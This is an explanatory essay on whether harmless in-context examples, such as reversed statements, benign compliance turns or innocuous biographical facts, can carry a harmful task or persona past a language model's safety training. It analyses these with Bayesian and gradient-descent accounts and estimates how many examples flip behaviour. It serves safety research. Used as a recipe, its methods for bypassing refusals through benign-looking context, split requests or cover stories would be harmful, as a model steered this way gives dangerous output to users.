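# How Harmless Examples in a Prompt Can Carry a Harmful Task

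## What does it mean for harmless examples to carry a harmful task?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its input, with no change to the model. For example, a few English sentences paired with their French translations can lead a model to translate the next sentence. The task is defined by what the examples have in common, so a set of examples can convey a task that no single one shows. AI safety researchers have begun to ask whether examples that are each harmless can lead a model to do harm, and whether models trained to refuse dangerous requests would refuse in such cases.

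A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its processing units, hold what it has learned. Developers set the weights in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a first stage of pre-training on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model", and a second stage that refines the base model for use. Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, but the prompt changes from one request to the next. The prompt is the text that the model receives before it writes anything.

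In-context learning became prominent in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) specified tasks for the model purely as text. Few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompts held a single example, and zero-shot prompts held only an instruction in ordinary language. None of these methods changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning, which usually takes thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training.

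Each worked example is a demonstration, which consists of an input and its output. The query is the final input, which the model must answer itself. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, describe demonstrations as the basic description of the intended task, and set out an influential account on which the model performs a kind of Bayesian inference about which task, or latent concept, lies behind the text. In the notation of *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model's prediction for a query $x_q$ is

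$$\hat{y}_q = \arg\max_{y} P_\theta(y \mid C, x_q),$$

where $C$ is the set of demonstrations and $\theta$ stands for the weights. This version covers tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, though the same conditional probability governs free text. The weights are the same with or without demonstrations. Whatever influence the demonstrations have, they have it by standing to the right of the bar.

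### Content and task structure

Suppose each demonstration in a prompt turns an everyday statement into its opposite. "The shop is open" becomes "The shop is closed", "The soup is hot" becomes "The soup is cold", and so on for a dozen more. No demonstration mentions a road, and none would hurt anyone who acted on it. The query is the road-safety rule "Drivers must stop at a red light". A model that has picked up the pattern will write the opposite of that rule, which is dangerous advice.

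The content of a demonstration is its words, topic and facts. The task structure is the relation between input and output that the demonstrations share. Here the content is shops and soup, and the structure is reversal. Psychologists have long treated analogy similarly, as the transfer of relational knowledge to a new problem. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* (2026) traces this view to work by Gentner in 1983. Researchers have also given language models reversal tasks. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) includes a task where the model must give the antonym of an adjective ("happy" gives "sad"), and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) sets a similar task through demonstrations alone, without naming it.

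The demonstrations fit more than one relation between input and output. A model could turn "The shop is open" into "The shop is closed" by swapping in an antonym, by negating the sentence or, if the shop is in fact open, by writing a falsehood. These methods give different results on the road-safety rule. Negation gives the statement that drivers need not stop at a red light, while swapping "red" for "green" gives a rule that drivers must stop where the traffic behind expects them to move. Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that understanding a negated sentence requires recognising the negating expression and working out how much of the sentence it covers. Demonstrations this short give little practice in the second step. They also don't show whether the rule has exceptions. Every demonstration fits both "write the opposite" and "write the opposite unless somebody might get hurt", so a model could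 infer either.

Whether the reversed rule does harm depends on who sees the whole prompt. Anyone who does, such as a teacher who asked for opposites, will recognise a word game that the model has played correctly, and it is fair to say that no harm is done. But software often passes on only the model's output, and a learner driver who receives the last line without the rest has received bad advice. Because the harm depends on this missing context, the example is useful mainly as a simple illustration of how combining a relation with a query can produce harm when neither is harmful by itself.

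The technical literature on demonstrations uses the word "harmful" in a different sense. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) observes that a demonstration can be valid by itself and still be "harmful as contextual evidence", meaning that it leads to a wrong prediction, not that it endangers people. The observation also applies to safety, because checking demonstrations one at a time, whether for correctness or for safety, doesn't examine their joint effect.

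### Safety training

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it has not been specifically taught to refuse such a task. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continued the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then added stray facts about governors, gambling law and the calendar, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

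Lambert divides that further training into three methods, and developers use all of them to shape what a model will and will not do:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues the next-word training of the base model on carefully chosen questions and answers. The model learns the format of a conversation and the manner of an assistant.
- Preference optimisation works on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score answers and then adjust the language model towards high scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the scoring model and learns from the pairs directly.
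- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and rewards success.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Lambert names safety as an early and popular use of preference methods, which made models both helpful and harmless across varied datasets. These methods differ in kind from supervised fine-tuning, and the difference may matter for demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model word by word towards a given answer, whereas preference optimisation compares whole answers and also shows the model which ones to avoid.

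Safety training changes a model's weights and demonstrations change only the prompt, but both affect the model's output. In the reversal example, they push the model toward different outputs, if safety training covers the case. It might not, because the query contains no improper request and refusal has limits.

### A rule, a habit or a persona

The simplest thing that harmless demonstrations might carry is a rule, such as reversal. The rule does harm only when somebody applies it to the wrong input. Many ordinary text operations have this property. For example, removing qualifications from a sentence is good editing in a film review but bad practice on a medicine label.

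Demonstrations might instead carry a habit of complying. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separate two sorts of example in which the assistant complies. In a harmless-help demonstration (their term is "benign compliance"), the user asks for something innocent and the assistant helps. In a harmful-help demonstration, the user asks for something harmful and the assistant does not refuse. If a model learns from either sort only that assistants do as they are asked, then a long run of recipes and travel tips could make it more likely to answer a dangerous question at the end. One obvious reason to doubt this, which Dai and Patel build into one of their hypotheses, is that the model already helps with harmless requests, so demonstrations of it doing so add no new information. Unlike the innocent road-safety query, the query that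 tests for a habit of complying must itself be a harmful request. Researchers then measure the compliance rate, the share of such requests that the model does not refuse.

The remaining candidate is a persona. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* describes a language model in conversation as simulating an assistant, whose persona comes from what the model infers about the source of the text so far. Training is meant to keep that persona helpful and harmless, but the behaviour shown in the prompt also affects it. A prompt can contain answers that are each innocuous but together fit one notorious person. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* introduced this idea for fine-tuning, with a dataset of answers that match Adolf Hitler's profile but are "individually harmless and not unique to Hitler", such as a taste for Wagner. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce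 weird generalisation*, moved such facts into the prompt. One of their examples is a birthplace in Austria near the German border, which fits millions of people. The relevant queries are innocent too, such as whom the model would invite to dinner, so any harm would come from the persona in which the model answers.

### Why disguised wording is a different matter

A better-known way around refusals is to hide a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing requests or breaking them into smaller steps. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* studies a related disguise, in which the context gives a plausible, innocent reason for a risky action.

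In these cases the harmful content is in the prompt, and a sufficiently alert reader could recover it by decoding the code word or removing the cover story. The reversed statements about the shop and the soup have no second meaning to recover. The habit of complying differs from disguise for another reason, since its query is openly harmful and the demonstrations conceal nothing.

The distinction is sometimes unclear, because someone who splits a harmful request into small questions also presents pieces that are each harmless, like the biographical facts. But the user puts together the answers to a split request, whereas with a persona the model draws the conclusion from the pieces and then acts on it elsewhere. A defence that checks for hidden meaning might catch a split request if it tracks the whole conversation, but it would need something more to predict what a model will infer from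 a list of someone's tastes.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Two claims about harmless demonstrations tend to run together. The strong claim is that they are enough by themselves to produce harm. The weak claim is that they change its probability. Writing $D$ for a set of demonstrations that are each harmless, $q$ for the query and $H$ for a harmful output, the weak claim is

$$P(H \mid D, q) \neq P(H \mid q).$$

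The strong claim holds only if $P(H \mid q)$ is low, $P(H \mid D, q)$ is high, and nothing else in the prompt, such as a harmful demonstration, an instruction to misbehave or a concealed request, accounts for the difference. Kim, Berczi and Ududec make this claim for personas, writing that "benign data suffices in context", without fine-tuning or demonstrations of harmful behaviour.

The weak claim does not specify whether harmless demonstrations make harm more or less likely. They could make it less likely, for example by cueing a model to act as a well-behaved assistant. The weak claim could also easily be true for reasons unrelated to the relation the demonstrations share. Adding fifty demonstrations makes a prompt longer and more uniform, and either change might slightly alter a model's answers. To attribute an effect to the shared relation, an experimenter has to compare $D$ with the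 same number of harmless demonstrations in the same format that lack that relation.

The strong claim is almost trivial for a base model given the reversed statements, because nothing in plain text prediction distinguishes statements about road rules from statements about shops. It becomes interesting for a model with safety training. For the habit of complying, the words "by themselves" need some care, because the query itself contains a harmful request. In that case, the strong claim can only mean that demonstrations of harmless help are enough to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

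Developers would also need to respond differently depending on which claim holds. If the strong claim holds for a model, removing every harmful demonstration from its prompts cannot make it safe. If only the weak claim holds, harmless demonstrations are one influence among several, and whether anyone needs to act depends on the size and direction of their effect.

### Where demonstrations come from

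Developers write many of the demonstrations that appear in prompts. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It also advises that they "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns". This advice is about ordinary quality, but it implies that a set of examples can convey more than its author meant. Anthropic's *best practices for prompt engineering* similarly warns that recent models attend very closely to details in examples.

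Other prompts draw on an example library. Software scores every stored example against the query and inserts the top few. According to *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, existing methods usually score by similarity of words or meaning, comparing the query with each stored input and ignoring the output. The relation between input and output therefore plays no part in the selection. This makes it somewhat artificial to imagine the running example arising by accident, since a retriever given a road-safety query would pass over examples about shops and soup if the library held anything about traffic. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), which concerns models that carry out multi-step tasks, discusses an alternative that picks examples as a set, because examples that are each relevant to a query can still together omit something the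 model needs to solve it.

Conversations produce demonstrations without anybody choosing them. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's interface keeps no memory between requests by default, so the developer's software resends the full conversation each time. Each earlier exchange comes back as an input followed by an output, which is the form of a demonstration, so a long, ordinary chat amounts to a series of demonstrations of harmless help. The earlier replies need not come from the model, because developers can write assistant messages themselves. Dai and Patel also present their demonstrations as earlier turns of a conversation.

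Developers have the least control over examples that come from retrieved documents. Many systems look up material relevant to a query and paste it into the prompt. *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment* says this material is usually factual snippets, and instead retrieves complete records of how a model reasoned and acted on earlier cases. Unlike a snippet about opening hours, these records can serve as demonstrations. So can a page of questions and answers or a solved exercise, though the person who wrote it may never have had a language model in mind.

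## How does a model infer a task from examples?

A page of solved exercises follows one pattern throughout, so a reader who spots the pattern can guess what comes next. Language models train on enormous numbers of documents that follow a pattern in this way. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) argues that in-context learning is a by-product of that training. Its theory is precise enough to work out when harmless examples could convey a harmful task.

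### From coherent documents to demonstrations

Short biographies in an encyclopedia tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A model predicts the next word of such a page better if it infers early what kind of page it is. Xie and colleagues call the hidden property that makes a document coherent its latent concept. They treat every pretraining document as the result of two random draws, first a concept and then text that the concept makes likely. The concept isn't stated in the document, so the model has to infer it from the words so far.

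A prompt of demonstrations triggers the same inference. For example, one prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although nobody trained it specifically to learn from such lists. On this account, the model treats the list like any other unfinished document, inferring the concept that the lines share and continuing accordingly.

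The list is an odd document, however. A real biography moves from nationality to occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every join between two examples therefore gives the model some misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example carries enough information to outweigh the joins. The condition is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}},$$

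where $\theta^*$ is the concept behind the examples, $\theta$ is any rival concept, and $k$ is the length of an example in tokens (words or pieces of words). The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$ measures how much the two concepts differ in their predictions for the $j$-th token. The terms on the right bound the error that comes from the start of each example and from the separator between examples. If the condition holds for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, and the model's prediction approaches the best possible one. Every token in an example adds to the sum on the left, so the inputs count as evidence as well as the outputs.

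The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its pretraining data perfectly and that the concept behind the examples was in that data. Nobody can check the second assumption for GPT-3, because nobody has a list of the concepts in a large collection of web text.

### An artificial language with known concepts

To get around this, Xie and colleagues invented a language. Their dataset, GINC (short for Generative In-Context learning), has five concepts. Each is a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits symbols. The concept sets how likely each move is. The researchers generated 1,000 documents, with about 10 million tokens in total, and used them to train small transformers, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type. They then tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long.

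Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50 symbols, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer transformer reached 85%, and an LSTM reached 96%. In-context learning therefore doesn't require a huge model or anything specific to transformers.

Changing the training data gave more telling results. When all the documents came from a single concept, the network had nothing to infer in pretraining, and adding examples to the prompt later made no difference. In-context learning also failed after training on random sequences, even though these contained every possible pair of neighbouring symbols. A network trained on the original five concepts failed on prompts from five new ones.

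The failure on new concepts implies that demonstrations select a task from those a model has already learned. This does little to rule out harmful tasks, since ordinary text is full of opposites, sarcasm and villains. It is unclear whether a model that has seen reversal only in word games could apply it to road rules. Xie and colleagues suggest, as a direction for further work, that a model might store operations such as copying or reordering separately from subject matter and combine the two in ways its training data never did. Reversing the statement about a red light would be one such combination.

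### How the evidence adds up

The theory can be written as a sum over concepts. In the notation of Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, with $c$ for a concept,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the output. The first factor is the probability of the output if $c$ is the right concept (this also depends on the query, which the formula leaves out). The second is the posterior, the concept's weight after the model has processed the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to $p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$. The prior $p(c)$ is the concept's weight before any demonstrations, and the likelihood $p(x \mid c)$ measures how well the concept predicts them.

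Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this into a formula that can predict a model's behaviour from the number of examples. They consider only two possibilities, a target concept $c$, such as a persona, and its complement $c'$, which covers everything else. The logarithm of the odds then splits into two parts:

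$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The first part is the prior log odds, a constant $b$, which is negative for behaviour that a model rarely shows unprompted. The second part is the evidence. Suppose the prompt holds $N$ questions, each answered as the target persona would answer it. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that contradicts a concept lowers that concept's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All $N$ answers contradict the complement of the target concept and none contradict the target concept itself, so the evidence should grow in proportion to $N$.

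Real models respond to long prompts more weakly than this. Earlier work on prompts with many examples found that the benefit of each further example shrinks as a power law. If the $n$-th example contributes $A n^{-a}$, for constants $A$ and $a$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, then the total from $N$ examples is approximately

$$\int_0^N A\,n^{-a}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-a}\,N^{1-a} = g N^{1-a}.$$

This discount comes from Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, who model in-context learning as a weighted mixture of two Bayesian predictors, one that has memorised the training tasks and one that generalises beyond them. With it, the result is

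$$\text{log odds} = b + g N^{1-a}, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log odds}}}.$$

For example, let $b = -4$, $g = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, so that the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. The table shows the resulting probabilities, along with those for a lower prior, $b = -8$.

| Examples ($N$) | Log odds for $b=-4$ | Probability for $b=-4$ | Probability for $b=-8$ |
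|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

With $b = -4$, the first four examples raise the probability by only ten percentage points, but the next twelve raise it by 38. Someone who tested a prompt with four examples and found little effect would be wrong to expect little effect from sixteen. The probability passes one half at

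$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{g}\right)^{1/(1-a)},$$

which is 16 for the first prior and 64 for the second. Doubling the size of $b$ thus quadruples the number of examples needed. But as long as the examples favour the target concept at all, $g$ is positive and no prior holds out forever.

### The fit to a real model

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on the version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that was trained to follow instructions. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, each of which asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The sets cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is yes for half of the questions and no for the rest, so a model can't match the persona just by agreeing. Prompts contained between 0 and 128 answered questions, and the researchers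 averaged the results of 100 random prompts at each length.

They also varied the strength of activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations to push its output towards a chosen behaviour. (Task vectors, which come from demonstrations of a task, are a related tool.) In their mathematical model, steering adds a term proportional to its strength to the log odds, so it acts like a change in the prior. They fitted four numbers for each combination of language model and dataset: $b$, $g$, $a$ and the effect of steering.

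Predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five datasets. The correlation for the crossover point $N^*$ was 0.97. Two other models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, gave overall correlations of 0.98 and 0.97. The formula also worked for a task with three possible answers, learning scrambled labels for the mood of financial news (0.96). It worked somewhat less well for traits that the model already tended to show (0.87).

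The correlations are impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fit, but most of these fell between strengths they had included. They did not fit the formula to short prompts and then predict the results for long ones, which would be more useful to a developer worried about long conversations. The probabilities are also close to 1 over much of the range, so a formula that is accurate there will produce a high correlation even if it is less accurate elsewhere.

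Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, tried to predict models' performance on long prompts from their performance on short ones. They trained small models on a GINC dataset, fitted a similar Bayesian formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The formula's error was 0.049, against 0.062 for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. But when they fitted whole curves from seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, the four formulas did about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The researchers therefore say only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how real models behave.

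The demonstrations in the persona experiments were also not harmless in the relevant sense, because the answers openly express the trait. The results concern how evidence accumulates once it points towards a concept, not whether harmless demonstrations provide any such evidence. The theory's answer to that second question depends on the kind of task.

### The exception argument

The reversed statements about the shop and the soup left open whether the rule has an exception for dangerous cases, such as the road-safety query. Let $R$ be the task "always reverse" and $E$ the task "reverse unless dangerous". On harmless statements the two tasks require exactly the same output. Every harmless demonstration $d_i$ is therefore equally likely under both, and

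$$\log \frac{p(R \mid d_1,\dots,d_N)}{p(E \mid d_1,\dots,d_N)} = \log \frac{p(R)}{p(E)} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(d_i \mid R)}{p(d_i \mid E)} = \log \frac{p(R)}{p(E)} + 0.$$

In the belief-dynamics formula, this is the case $g = 0$. Even ten thousand demonstrations would not change the odds between the two tasks. Those odds would depend only on the prior, which safety training helps shape. This is a deduction from the theory, not an experimental result.

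The demonstrations can still make harm more likely, because they rule out everything that isn't reversal. Suppose that before any demonstrations $R$ has a probability of 0.005, $E$ has 0.015, and all other tasks share the remaining 0.98. A long run of shop-and-soup examples eliminates the other tasks, and $R$ and $E$ divide the whole probability in their original ratio of one to three. The probability of "always reverse" has risen fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.25, and there it stops. In general the ceiling is

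$$\frac{p(R)}{p(R) + p(E)}.$$

If safety training had made the exception 999 times as probable as the exceptionless rule, the ceiling would be 0.001. So the weak claim, that harmless demonstrations change the probability of harm, holds in both cases. Whether the strong claim also holds depends on how probable each rule was under the model before it saw the demonstrations.

A posterior of 0.25 could affect the model's behaviour in two ways. If the model averages over concepts, as the sum above implies, it will write the dangerous rule about a quarter of the time. If it acts only on the most probable concept, which statisticians call model selection, it will always follow $E$ and never write the rule. Bigelow and colleagues found signs of selection in a 2023 study of coin flips. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence of flips came from a random process, and as a repeating pattern grew longer,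 its answer switched abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". But averaging can also produce a steep switch when each further flip provides strong evidence, so the result doesn't show which one the model does.

A demonstration could separate $R$ from $E$ only if its input was dangerous to reverse. An output that reversed such an input would be strong evidence against the exception, but it would make the demonstration harmful. An output that left an input such as "Keep medicines away from children" unchanged would be harmless, and it would be strong evidence against "always reverse". So if the output of a harmless demonstration shifts the odds between the two rules, it shifts them towards the safe one.

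Inputs complicate this a little because, in the theory of Xie and colleagues, they are also evidence about the task. A careful author who intended an exception might have included an example of it, so fifty demonstrations without one could slightly favour "always reverse". But an author who cared about danger might have avoided dangerous statements altogether, in which case their absence would favour the exception. Both effects are probably small.

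A second theorem by Xie and colleagues covers concepts that fit the examples equally well. It bounds the error from confusing them, assuming that the query comes from the same source as the examples. Under that assumption, the concepts make similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error. A road-safety rule that follows examples about shops and soup violates the assumption, and it is the kind of query on which $R$ and $E$ give different answers.

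Some experimental evidence suggests that when examples fit more than one task, a model's built-in preferences decide which one it infers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features, such as a text's sentiment and its punctuation, predicted the labels equally well. The models showed clear preferences and strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation. The researchers also tested ways to shift these preferences, such as adding a plain-language instruction or choosing label words with a relevant meaning. None of the examples involved danger, so the study doesn't show whether a model would favour a rule or the same rule with a safety exception.

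The habit of complying has the same form as the reversal example. "Always help" and "help unless the request is harmful" predict the same reply to a request for a recipe, so demonstrations of harmless help should not shift the odds between them. Experiments that vary what the assistant helps with can test this prediction directly.

### Why personas are different

The argument fails for a persona, because facts about a person are usually more likely under some personas than others. Many people like Wagner, but the proportion is higher among people with Hitler's biography than among people in general. Each such fact multiplies the odds of the Hitler persona by the ratio of the first proportion to the second, even though the fact is harmless and identifies nobody on its own.

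Suppose, for illustration, that each fact is three times as likely under the notorious persona as under an ordinary one, and that the prior odds of the notorious persona are one in a million. If the facts are independent and the model uses them fully, thirteen facts make the notorious persona the more probable one, since $3^{13}$ is about 1.6 million. If the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of facts, with the same $g$ of $\log 3$, it takes about 158. Real biographical facts also overlap. Someone born in Austria may be more likely to enjoy German opera anyway, so the second fact adds less evidence than it would if the two were independent.

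The theory therefore predicts a ceiling for reversal with an exception that no amount of harmless material can break, but it predicts that enough harmless material will eventually lead a model to take on a persona. A strong prior against the persona only increases the amount needed. This prediction, too, is reasoned from the theory, and it can be tested by checking whether models given such facts do take on the persona.

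### How much the prior can explain

Both arguments treat safety training as setting the prior. Arora and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. According to their fits, tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviours but did not stop the model from learning them in context. With enough examples of the unsafe behaviour, the posterior approached its maximum in both versions.

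In their experiments on small models, modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior, but preference optimisation with DPO also changed how well the model predicted text within each concept. It even made the favoured concept's own text less likely. If something similar happens in large models, safety training could affect $p(y \mid c)$ as well as $p(c)$. A model might then correctly infer "always reverse" and still decline to apply it to a road-safety rule. The exception argument would overstate the danger for such a model, because it concerns only which task the model infers.

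The belief-dynamics formula also simplifies by allowing only two concepts, the target persona and a complement that groups everything else under one prior. The exception argument requires at least three possibilities, and a real model presumably has a great many, including "reverse, but add a warning". Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only binary concepts. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models build and use abstract representations of concepts during in-context inference, but that doesn't show how finely those concepts divide.

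Model size matters too. Bigelow and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. When they tried Llama-3.1-70B, the formula fitted as well as before, but the model adopted the personas after only a few examples. If this trend continues, thresholds measured on small models will be too high for large ones.

The formula also describes averages, since the researchers fitted it to the mean over 100 prompts of each length. They remark that it fits averages better than the raw data. A smooth average can hide abrupt changes. If half of the prompts switched a model completely at 10 examples and the other half at 22, the average at 16 would be one half, even though the model had switched completely on half of the prompts and not at all on the rest. A developer who knew $N^*$ could estimate how many examples a typical prompt needs to switch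 a model, but not how many a particular prompt needs.

A more basic objection is that language models may not be Bayesian at all. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a learner sees 50 coin flips, makes up more flips from its own predictions, and then predicts again. On average, its predictions should stay the same, because invented data contain no new information. With coin flips, most of the models came close to this when they generated 25 more flips, but clear deviations were more common at 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even on short runs. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but noted that their tests were small and artificial.

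The order of examples poses a similar problem, because the log-odds formula counts demonstrations but ignores their sequence. On GINC, Xie and colleagues found that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. The Bayesian formula is probably best read as a rough description of average behaviour, not as the procedure a network carries out.

### The rival account: gradient descent

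Another line of research tries to describe the procedure a model uses to infer a task. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, measures the network's error on some examples and then adjusts its weights slightly to reduce that error. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) that a transformer does something equivalent while it processes a prompt, without changing its weights.

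Their starting point is the simplest kind of learner, which predicts $y = Wx$ for a table of numbers $W$. One step of gradient descent on $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, replaces $W$ with

$$W + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^{\top}.$$

If $W$ starts at zero, the prediction for a query $x_q$ after this step is

$$\hat{y}_q = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \,(x_i^{\top} x_q).$$

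After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, a linear model's prediction is a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each weighted in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the text, computes similar weighted sums. Von Oswald and colleagues showed how to set the weights of a single simplified attention layer so that it carries out exactly one step of gradient descent. They then trained such layers on simple regression problems, and the trained layers behaved almost identically to gradient descent. They expected this to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in full transformers. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the broader claim that in-context learning in GPT models is a form of implicit fine-tuning, and reported that the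 two behave similarly on real tasks.

If the formula carried over to language, harm from demonstrations about shops would spread to a query about traffic only to the extent that the network represents the two as similar. On the Bayesian account, the demonstrations identify a rule, and the rule applies to every case its definition covers. How well a task transfers to a new subject is therefore evidence for choosing between the accounts.

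The gradient account has not held up well on real language models. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that the hand-built solution needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the matrices in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA are not that sparse. A gradient step also averages over all the examples, so their order cannot matter, but LLaMA's outputs changed when the researchers rearranged eight demonstrations. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. According to a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a later re-examination of the work on GPT models found problems with its metrics and baselines, and only a weak correlation between in-context learning and gradient descent.

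Other researchers have kept the general idea but proposed different algorithms. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers implement a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the idea to prompts that score each example and links these to reinforcement learning, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions.

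The two accounts may be compatible, since one describes what a model computes and the other describes how it does so. Zhou and colleagues describe work in which transformers were trained on linear problems. At some sizes, their predictions resembled those of gradient descent or other standard methods, and they approached Bayesian estimates as the models grew larger and deeper.

The core of the exception argument holds whichever account is right. Gradient descent learns from errors, and two rules that give the same outputs on every demonstration make the same errors, so the harmless demonstrations give the model no information about the exception. What the model then does with the road-safety rule depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from one input to another, which together take over the role of the prior.

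## Can the inferred task be separated from the content of the examples?

The examples about the shop and the soup can affect a road-safety rule only if a model applies their shared relation to a subject none of them mentions. Some researchers have studied this step by changing the examples and measuring what a model can still do. Others have looked inside the network for a representation of the task and tested whether it works without the examples it came from.

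### Recognising a task and learning one

A well-known early result suggested that the relation between inputs and outputs in the demonstrations hardly matters. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations of tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, then replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Even when every label was wrong, a model with extra training in learning from demonstrations kept 92% of the demonstrations' benefit on classification tasks, though another model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points.

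Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences from another collection lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to generate the label itself. Giving the inputs without labels was generally no better than giving no demonstrations. So much of the benefit of the demonstrations came from their content. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" were enough to indicate sentiment classification, which the model could already do.

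If models always worked this way, the reversed statements would pose little risk, because a query about traffic doesn't resemble statements about shops. But the random-label test shows only that a model can manage without the relation when the task is familiar. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, therefore distinguished two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and outputs, without using the information about which output goes with which input. In symbols, a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

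$$p_\theta(y \mid x_q, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_q, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

so shuffling the outputs among the demonstrations would make no difference. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

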